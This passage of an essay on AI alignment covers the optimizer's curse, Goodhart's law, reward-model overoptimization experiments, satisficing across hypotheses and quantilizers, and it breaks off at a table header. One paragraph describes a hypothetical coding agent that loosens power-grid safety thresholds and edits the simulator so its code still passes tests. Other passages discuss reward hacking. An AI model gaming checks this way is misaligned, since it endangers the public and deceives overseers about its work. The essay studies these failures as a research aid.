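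That last judgment matters for minorities. Suppose the chooser in the four-option example has a small survey of group B instead of the two hypotheses. The survey puts the group's utility from X at −20, with an error variance of 100. The chooser assumes that the two groups want similar things, so it sets the prior mean to group A's utility from X, which is 10, and the prior variance to 25. The survey gets a weight of 25/125 = 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 4. X then has an expected average welfare of 8.8, and the chooser picks it.

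With a prior variance of 400, the survey would get a weight of 0.8 and the estimate would be −14. X's expected average would fall to 5.2, below those of both Z and Y. Small groups are especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because fewer answers mean a larger error variance and more shrinkage toward whatever the chooser assumed. If the groups really are alike, the same shrinkage improves the estimate.

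### Errors that optimization seeks out

The optimizer's curse involves errors that are as likely to help one option as another. A powerful optimizer can also find the places where an estimate is systematically wrong. Goodhart's law covers both cases, and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four types in 2018. Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models:

- Regressional Goodhart is the effect behind the optimizer's curse, in which the estimate equals the true value plus independent noise.
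- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when the estimate relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
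- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system being trained actively manipulates the estimate. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models too weak to do this.

Gao and colleagues prove that when values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true value at a given estimate follows the shrinkage formula. This expected value therefore rises with the estimate, but more slowly. Such noise can make a chooser overconfident, but it can't cause overoptimization, in which the expected true value falls as the estimate rises.

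*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a hypothetical case of the more dangerous kind. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to make both changes.

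Developers use the KL penalty to keep a system close to a policy they trust, but that policy is often learned by imitating people. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an idealized imitator that makes Bayesian predictions over all computable hypotheses. In an unfamiliar situation, this imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviors that the people it imitates would never choose. An optimizer can then adopt such a behavior with only a small KL penalty.

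Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy with a nearly maximal score has a small KL divergence from the imitator. This is true no matter how safely the imitated people behaved. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because unprecedented simple events keep occurring. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mixtral 8x7B, they found that it rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability and that training exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

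In principle, Bayesian reasoning handles these errors too. A chooser who knew that the estimate was unreliable for some options would lower the estimated values of those options. But the chooser would need to know how the estimate fails where nobody has collected data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal and Pareto distributions are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the estimated reward U as the true utility V plus an error X. They show that when the error is heavy-tailed, the estimated reward can become arbitrarily high with no gain in true utility, even when KL divergence is limited.

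The proof constructs a policy that rarely does anything unusual:

1. Choose a high threshold t. The new policy copies the base policy, except that it produces responses with an estimated reward above t with total probability c/t.
2. These responses contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the expected estimated reward, and c can be as large as one likes.
3. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t) × log((c/t) / P₀(U > t)), where P₀(U > t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t.
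4. With a heavy tail, −log P₀(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the base policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, which gives an average reward of 1.5. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base policy. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a divergence of 0.0003. If the reward were instead normally distributed under the base policy with a variance of 1, raising its average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5.

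In the heavy-tailed case, the true utility V hardly changes if V is light-tailed, because a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is close to zero must then have an expected utility close to the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

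They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without bound. This result depends on the error being independent. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the estimate is noisy for options with true values between −1 and 1 but exact for all others. The estimate is still unbiased for every option, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 2, almost all the options with extremely high estimates have true values between −1 and 1.

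A satisficer with a high threshold can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all options whose estimated reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true utility back to that of an option picked at random from all the options.

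Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also used an optimization method to search for text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

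A chooser who knows that errors are heavy-tailed can correct for them. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error variance is 0.25 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest. (This mixture is technically light-tailed, but it illustrates the effect of occasional huge errors.) The chooser would shrink an estimate of 1.5 to about 1.2, but an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, because the 10 almost certainly comes from one of the rare large errors. Someone who maximizes the raw estimate, or who applies the usual shrinkage formula with a single error variance, would pick the 10.

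### Experiments on overoptimization

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had rarely measured it carefully, because collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held back the rest for validation.

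They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the gains in gold score fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

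Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone couldn't make the gold score fall.

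Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, return to the question of how much data a given amount of optimization needs. Their theory uses the same mathematics as the optimizer's curse, but for real gains instead of errors. Responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at most:

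σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and they provide no information about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected benefit of choosing the best of about 2pM normal draws, which grows like √(2 log(2pM)). More data has sharply diminishing returns, so if p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this upper limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), because a larger budget adds risk without a matching gain.

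In the experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score each one reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

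The theory doesn't explain why true reward eventually falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses the posterior mean of the true reward, given the comparisons, as the proxy. For any policy based on that data, the proxy's expected score equals the expected true reward, so optimizing it further can't lower the expected true reward, but this isn't guaranteed for real proxies.

In both sets of experiments, a single model supplied the "true" reward by giving each response one score, so neither measured how preferences differ between people. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, but the noise was random variation around the same score. They leave tests with human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge another gap, between the labels people give and what they want. Both sets of experiments therefore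 concern ignorance about a single target, and a policy at the peak of one of these curves could still leave a minority badly off.

The curves are also hard to use in practice, because plotting them requires the true reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI systems. A trained model falls short of its objective because it can't represent every function, its data is finite, and training stops before finding the best solution. The objective also captures the developers' intentions imperfectly. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, they say, developers can't tell a harmless gap from one that becomes disastrous under strong optimization. They conclude that optimization needs a principled limit. Their argument shows that the danger can't be ruled out, but not that it is likely.

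### When a misspecified objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues state conditions under which strong optimization of an imperfect objective provably leads to catastrophe. Their agent knows how the world works and picks the policy that maximizes a proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. They compare its performance with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the world or about what people want. One such policy is to leave a power grid under its current human management. The "primordial value" is the best result of maximizing an objective that contains no information about what people want. Catastrophe means falling below a safety threshold that lies between the two values.

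Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × KL(Bern(v) ‖ Bern(u))

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained that way. Bern(v) is a coin flip that comes up heads with probability v. In each possible world, there is a highest probability with which an agent that understands the world could bring about a given outcome. Averaging this probability over the possible worlds gives one number for each outcome, and the largest of these numbers is a, which measures attainability.

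If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. The bound divides by a because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify enough of them for at least one to be within reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for their coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends heavily on such guesses.

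It also depends on strong assumptions. One is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. The others are that what people want is independent of what the agent can attain, that the objective stays fixed after the agent starts to learn about the world, and that the agent maximizes this objective perfectly. The definition of catastrophe also requires that pursuing an arbitrary goal competently be much worse than acting without information.

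Independence between outcomes is the least realistic of these assumptions, since reward models are useful only because judgments about some responses carry over to others. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within known clusters of similar outcomes, but none between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, an agent that can't reach one outcome in a cluster probably can't reach the others. Generalization across clusters could reduce the information needed, but they leave that possibility to future work. They also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, which would avoid specifying everything in advance.

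The same model gives a reason to optimize a little. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law" for an agent that maximizes the proxy minus a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. For any limit on how many bits the proxy can contain, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure beat the contemporary value, provided that those policies sometimes differ in true value. Quantilizers and KL penalties are two ways to limit the pressure. The theorem doesn't show how to find a beneficial level, or whether one exists for the proxy a developer already has.

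## What it means to satisfice across a distribution

One way to limit optimization is to satisfice, or stop at an option that is good enough. Economists and philosophers use the word for a method of search, a moral claim, and a way to choose when several hypotheses remain plausible, but only the third use involves a whole distribution.

### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon describes a homeowner who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this "aspiration level." The seller only has to judge whether each offer is satisfactory, which requires much less information than maximizing does. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences when looking eight moves ahead for each player, but he examined fewer than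 100 by searching for a good move instead of the best one.

A seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One of Simon's answers is that the seller may never have both offers at once, and in that case a threshold can be the best policy. Simon shows that the best threshold on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell the house by the third day. On the last day the seller takes any offer, which averages $15,000, so the second day's threshold is $15,000. Half of the second day's offers beat that threshold, and those average $17,500. The other half are refused, and the seller then gets $15,000 on average on the third day. A seller who waits on the first day can therefore expect $16,250, which is the first day's threshold.

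This calculation requires the full distribution of offers. Simon thought most sellers lack it and instead start with a high price, watch the offers that come in and adjust the price. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research on such methods. It concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows every possible outcome and its probability, but can do better when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or when finding the best option would take too much computation.

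The philosopher Michael Slote made a bolder claim in 1984. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) reports his view that a homeowner may accept a large sum even when they know they could get a higher one for no extra effort. Simon's seller stops because the next offer is uncertain, but that reason doesn't apply in Slote's case.

*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) also distinguishes between "good enough" as a fixed level and as a share of what is possible. Suppose the fixed level is an average welfare of 6, and the share is half of the largest possible improvement. If the average is 6.5, an official who uses the fixed level need do nothing more, but one who uses the share must still achieve half of the possible improvement. If the average is 2 and cannot rise above 4, the fixed level requires the official to gain both available points, while the share requires only one.

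### Scoring options across hypotheses

Threshold satisficing applies a fixed standard under each plausible hypothesis. Mogensen and Thorstad study it as a rule for "deep uncertainty," where the evidence is too poor to support a single probability distribution. They take the idea from Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts using this method run computer models of many possible futures and look for policies that perform acceptably across a wide range of them.

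In the notation of the four-option example, the rule gives each option the score:

V(x) = μ({h : W(x, h) ≥ t})

Here t is the threshold, the braces contain every hypothesis under which the average welfare of x reaches t, and μ measures the size of that set. The chooser chooses the option with the highest V(x). If μ is the chooser's own probability, V(x) is the probability that x is good enough.

In Mogensen and Thorstad's version, each h is a probability distribution over states of the world, and x has to reach a threshold of expected utility. They leave out uncertainty about values for simplicity, so applying the rule to hypotheses about preferences goes beyond their argument. Lempert and colleagues' definition of a robust strategy, however, requires good performance under different measures of value.

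With the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 as μ, the four options score as follows:

| Threshold | X | Z | Y | S | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All four |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Z, Y and S |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Z and Y |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Z |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All four |

At a threshold of 6 or 7, the rule avoids the gamble on X. At 8 it picks X, which passes with probability 0.6, while Z is certain to fall short by 0.8 points and scores 0. The rule ignores the size of a shortfall, so it would pick X however badly group B fared under hypothesis 2. A high threshold therefore makes a satisficer gamble, and in this case the gamble also lowers expected average welfare from 7.2 to 6.88. (The robust satisficing model, an optimization method with a similar name, also fixes a target but takes account of how fast performance falls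 below it.)

Simon suggested that people lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise them when such options are easy to find. Here the starting point would decide the outcome. A chooser who starts at 9 and lowers the threshold until some option passes under at least one hypothesis stops at 8.8 and picks X, which has the highest best case. A chooser who starts at 4 and raises the threshold while some option still passes under both hypotheses stops at 7.2 and picks Z, which has the highest worst case.

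A group may also find it hard to agree on a threshold. A shopper can easily decide what counts as a good enough apple, but *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that the members of a group may disagree about how much of each good is enough, or even about which goods matter. Someone acting on behalf of a population therefore has to estimate the standard for "good enough" as well.

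A threshold on the average also doesn't protect group B, since Z passes at 6 and at 7 while leaving that group with a utility of 0. Because Z has a higher average than Y under both hypotheses, no such threshold could favor Y over Z. Simon's paper describes an alternative for group decisions, in which each member has a separate payoff and an outcome is satisfactory only if every member reaches a set level. With a level of 6 for everyone, only Y would pass.

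### Hypotheses as voters

A chooser could instead count the hypotheses under which each option is best. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against this by comparing hypotheses to voters.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a policy that is optimal on the chooser's best guess may be disastrous on other hypotheses that the evidence also allows. Rules that consider only the most pessimistic hypothesis, or only the most pessimistic and the most optimistic, ignore the rest. They infer that a good rule should reflect how much of the whole set of hypotheses supports each option, much as an election reflects how many voters support each candidate.

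Different ways of counting this support correspond to different voting rules. In 1966 the operations researcher M. K. Starr proposed the "domain criterion," which picks the option that is optimal under the largest share of hypotheses. This resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite and the candidate with the most votes wins. Threshold satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable.

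Mogensen and Thorstad then argue that a good rule should avoid vote-splitting. In their example, voters choose between a carbon tax and a hybrid policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and the hybrid wins by 60% to 40%. Suppose the ballot instead offers two hybrids, one with a more generous subsidy, and the hybrid's supporters divide evenly between them. Under plurality voting, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each hybrid, although nobody has changed their mind about the tax. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one hybrid would presumably approve of the other, so both would still beat the tax.

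Sen's α, a condition named after the economist Amartya Sen, requires that an option that wins from one menu also win from any smaller menu that still includes it. Plurality voting violates this condition, because the tax wins against two hybrids but loses against one. Approval voting with a fixed threshold satisfies it, because each option's score depends only on its own performance. If nothing on the larger menu scores higher than the winner, nothing on the smaller menu does either. This guarantee no longer holds if voters approve only of their favorite, since approval voting then becomes plurality voting.

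The last premise is that vote-splitting is at least as serious among hypotheses as among people. Candidates can withdraw in favor of an ally, and voters can vote tactically, but hypotheses can do neither. The number of options is also largely arbitrary, because a planner can divide almost any policy into many slightly different versions. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that these are strong reasons to prefer a fixed threshold to the domain criterion.

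In the four-option example, the domain criterion picks X, which is best with probability 0.6. If X were listed as two versions, each best with probability 0.3, the criterion would instead pick Z, which is best with probability 0.4. Z has higher expected average welfare than X, but the criterion would switch to it only because the list of options had changed.

### Why the threshold has to be fixed

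Users of Robust Decision Making usually define "satisfactory" by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available under the same hypothesis. In a study of climate policy from 2000, for example, David Robalino and Robert Lempert identified 1,611 plausible combinations of model settings. They used these to build scenarios and measured the regret of a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two in each. (Minimax regret uses the same quantity but picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.)

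A regret standard can bring vote-splitting back, because adding an option can change which of the others count as satisfactory. Suppose the chooser in the four-option example accepts a regret of up to 2 points. Z and Y are within 2 points of the best option under both hypotheses, so they score 1. X is best under hypothesis 1, at 8.8, but falls 3.2 points short of Z under hypothesis 2, so it scores 0.6.

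A bolder version of X might have an average welfare of 9.5 under hypothesis 1 and 3.0 under hypothesis 2. Adding it puts Z and Y out of range under hypothesis 1, because they are now 2.3 and 2.7 points below the best option. Their scores fall to 0.4, while X keeps its 0.6 and ties for first with the new option. The new option has moved X above Z without changing how good either of them is. With a fixed threshold of 6, Z and Y would still score 1, and both versions of X would score 0.6.

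Lempert and colleagues defend using regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this consideration much less weight than immunity to spoilers. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, although every policy would then have zero regret.

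### Doubts about the voting argument

Mogensen and Thorstad themselves have doubts about the measure μ. To say that an option is good enough under "more" hypotheses, a chooser has to weigh sets of hypotheses against each other, and those weights look very much like probabilities. But the usual reason for adopting the rule is that the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities. Counting every hypothesis equally doesn't solve the problem, because splitting hypothesis 2 into two variants would lower X's score at a threshold of 8 from one-half to one-third.

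If the weights are probabilities, they combine into a single distribution, as the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out. Someone who gives equal weight to a 20% chance of harm and a 60% chance of harm is committed to a 40% chance overall. A chooser with a single distribution can maximize expected welfare, which removes much of the original case for satisficing.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Some philosophers think that poor evidence can justify an imprecise state of belief, represented by a set of probability distributions. No distribution in the set is uniquely correct, so a measure over the set does not give the probability that a given distribution is the correct one. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, and they concede that it doesn't work when the set contains possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true.

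That concession applies to the four-option example, in which one of the two hypotheses correctly describes what group B wants. The measure is then an ordinary probability, and threshold satisficing amounts to maximizing the expected value of a score that is 1 if an option reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the rule maximizes something, but only in what they call a "shallow sense." They compare it to tallying, a simple method of choosing between two options by counting the respects in which each is better.

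Even shallow maximization is subject to the optimizer's curse, because the chooser has to estimate each option's probability of passing. The problem is smaller when many options are almost certain to pass, since the chooser can't overestimate their probabilities by much. This is another reason to avoid very high thresholds, besides the gamble on X and the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

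Mogensen and Thorstad's other doubt is about the choice of voting rule. Even if approval voting is better than plurality voting, it may not be better than every other rule, and many of the others need no threshold. They consider this the strongest obstacle to the case for satisficing. In the four-option example, with the hypotheses as voters, X beats every other option by 60% to 40% in a head-to-head vote, because it is best under hypothesis 1. Borda count, which gives an option 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, picks Z with 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points, against 1.8 for X. Approval voting with a threshold of 6 leaves Z and Y tied. Borda count needs no threshold, but it has its own spoiler problem because adding an option can change the order of the others.

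There is also little evidence on how well the rule works in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad note that its users apply it to policies whose effects will take generations to appear, so they base their case on its intuitive appeal rather than its record. When the hypotheses are about what people want now, a chooser could sometimes check the results much sooner.

### Permission to choose something worse

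Threshold satisficing gives the same score to all options that pass under the same hypotheses, even if some are much better than others. Suppose an official could also choose a badly run version of Z that leaves everyone half a point worse off. Its average welfare would be 6.7 under both hypotheses, so at a threshold of 6 it would score 1, as Z does.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) makes a related objection to moral theories that permit any act with good enough results. Bradley formulates several versions and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. If Z were about to go ahead without any action from the official, such a theory could permit the official to replace it with the badly run version.

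Many defenders of satisficing want to keep morality from demanding too much, so their theories take the agent's personal sacrifice into account. Bradley argues that these versions also fail. *When Enough Is Not Enough* rejects fixed thresholds for both the good achieved and the burden on the agent, and proposes that the ratio of good to burden should be high enough. These accounts give a planner little reason to choose the badly run version of Z, because choosing Z itself would require no sacrifice from the planner.

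Mogensen and Thorstad give a simpler reply, making the threshold a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. The chooser first rules out options that aren't good enough across the hypotheses, then decides among the rest on other grounds, such as dominance. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Z dominates its badly run version, so the chooser can discard the badly run version.

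This answers the objection, but it leaves much of the decision to the second stage. If the chooser compares average welfare, Z also dominates Y, by 7.2 to 6.8 under both hypotheses. If the chooser compares each group's utilities, neither option dominates, because group A prefers Z and group B prefers Y. A chooser might also use the second stage to maximize estimated welfare, and the threshold would then be the only restraint. At a threshold of 4, all four options pass, and a chooser that maximizes welfare under the most likely hypothesis would pick X again.

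### Maximizing one reward with thresholds on others

Language models can combine satisficing and maximizing by maximizing one reward and only requiring others to be good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) describes SITAlign, a system that does this while a model writes, without retraining it. It might, for example, maximize a helpfulness score while requiring a minimum harmlessness score.

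A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each next token z, SITAlign looks for the policy π that maximizes:

E[Q₁(z)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[Qᵢ(z)] ≥ tᵢ for every other reward i

Qᵢ(z) is the score that the finished response can expect on reward i if it continues with z, tᵢ is the threshold for that reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original policy π₀. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

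1. A baseline model proposes ten candidate tokens.
2. For each candidate, baseline models write out possible continuations and the reward models score them, which gives an estimate of every Qᵢ(z).
3. The algorithm calculates a weight λᵢ for each reward that has a threshold. The weight is zero if the response would clear the threshold anyway. Finding the exact weights would be too slow, so a quadratic approximation supplies a direct formula.
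4. It multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp((Q₁ + Σ λᵢQᵢ) / β), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the original model considers two tokens equally likely. The first has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −14, while the second has 1 and −8. The harmlessness threshold is −12. If only helpfulness counted, the first token would have a probability of 73%, and expected harmlessness would be about −12.4, which is below the threshold. A weight of about 0.05 on harmlessness reduces the first token's probability to two-thirds and raises the average to −12. The system still chooses the first token most of the time, even though that token's score of −14 is below the threshold. The constraint applies to the average over possible choices, so it doesn't guarantee that each response meets the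 threshold.

The method assumes that scores above some level make little difference to people. To support this, Chehade and colleagues had a language model, Zephyr-7B-β, write 20 responses to each of a set of test prompts. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so a threshold of −12 still lets some harmful responses through.

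Two proven bounds limit how far the algorithm can fall short of the ideal solution. The first assumes that the weights are exactly right. The second covers the loss from approximating them, and it grows with the thresholds and the strength of the KL penalty. Both bounds measure the shortfall with the reward models' own scores, so they provide no protection if those scores don't reflect what people want.

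The experiments paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humor, and summary quality with faithfulness to the original text. GPT-4 compared each response with one from a baseline model, and the researchers recorded the "win-tie rate", which is how often the new response won or tied. They set the thresholds so that this rate would be 50% on the second goal of each pair. With harmlessness as the second goal, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, an earlier method that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. With humor as the second goal, it was about 10% higher.

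MOD did better on the second goal in each pair, including harmlessness, so SITAlign made a different trade-off and did not improve on every measure. SITAlign's formula for the next token is also a weighted combination of rewards, and it differs from MOD's mainly in that the thresholds determine the weights. A fuller comparison would vary MOD's weights until both methods were equally harmless and then compare their helpfulness. Raising SITAlign's threshold made responses less helpful, while the gains in harmlessness eventually leveled off.

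SITAlign uses one point estimate for each reward and maximizes the main one, so it does not satisfice across hypotheses about what people want. It can still favor outputs that the main reward mistakenly scores too high. Raising the other scores past their thresholds brings no further benefit, which might reduce overoptimization of those scores. Chehade and colleagues leave that question to future work.

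An experiment like Gao and colleagues' could answer that question by checking whether the gold score falls later, or by less, when some rewards have thresholds. Later work on similar methods has mostly examined other questions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested LARA, a method that scores several responses by helpfulness minus a weight times harmfulness and picks the highest. Its calibrated weight kept average harmfulness within the limit, while larger weights reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The experiment tested whether LARA could keep a measured score within a limit, but not whether that score remains accurate as optimization increases.

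*IR³* (2026) addresses overoptimization more directly. It divides a learned reward into a clean part and a part that reflects reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the reward model's flaws). One of its four proposed remedies caps the hacking part, using a penalty that rises when the model exceeds the cap and relaxes when it doesn't. The cap can restrain only the kinds of hacking that the method has correctly identified. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback can also slow overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

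## Quantilizers and other limits on optimization

A cap or threshold on a score only works if the score measures the right thing. A quantilizer instead restricts how far the chooser can depart from behavior that somebody already trusts. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A base distribution describes the trusted behavior by giving each option a probability. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarizes Taylor's proposal, gives the example of a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

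### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and works in three steps:

1. It ranks the options by estimated value.
2. It goes down the ranking until the options' combined base probability reaches q, and discards everything below that point.
3. It draws one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If π₀(x) is the base probability of option x, each option above the cutoff gets probability Q(x) = π₀(x)/q, and the option at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the options with nonzero base probability.

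Suppose the base distribution in the four-option example reflects what earlier officials did in similar cases, and gives S a probability of 0.5, Y 0.3, Z 0.15 and X 0.05. The quantilizer ranks the options by their average welfare under the most likely hypothesis, which puts X first, then Z, Y and S. With q = 0.5, it keeps X, Z and Y, whose base probabilities add up to 0.5, and doubles those probabilities. It then picks Y with probability 0.6, Z with 0.3 and X with 0.1.

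Group B gets −20 only if the draw is X and hypothesis 2 is true. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 under the base distribution, 0.04 for the quantilizer and 0.4 for the maximizer, which always picks X.

### The bound on hidden costs

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of option x, meaning the amount by which its estimated value exceeds its true value, and suppose that no hidden cost is negative. A quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It follows that:

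E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (π₀(x)/q)c(x) = E_π₀[c]/q

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden loss of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times. If hypothesis 2 is true, X has a hidden loss of 8.8 − 4.0 = 4.8 points of average welfare and the other options have none. The expected hidden loss is then 0.24 points under the base distribution, 0.48 for the quantilizer and 4.8 for the maximizer.

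The chooser doesn't need to know which options have hidden harms, only that the average harm under the base distribution is low. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a reason to expect low average harm when the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. A good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still show it in the demonstrations.

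Taylor also proved that if the chooser knows only that hidden costs are non-negative and average at most k under the base distribution, some quantilizer has the best guaranteed true value of any strategy. Let 1/q be the largest factor by which a strategy raises any option's probability relative to the base distribution. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on that option, and the strategy's expected hidden cost is k/q. A quantilizer with the same q has an expected hidden cost of at most k/q. It also has the highest estimated value of any strategy that raises probabilities by a factor of at most 1/q, because it raises those of the top-ranked options as far as this limit allows.

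With k = 0.24, the four-option example gives these figures:

| q | Estimated average welfare | Guaranteed average welfare | Chance that group B gets −20 |
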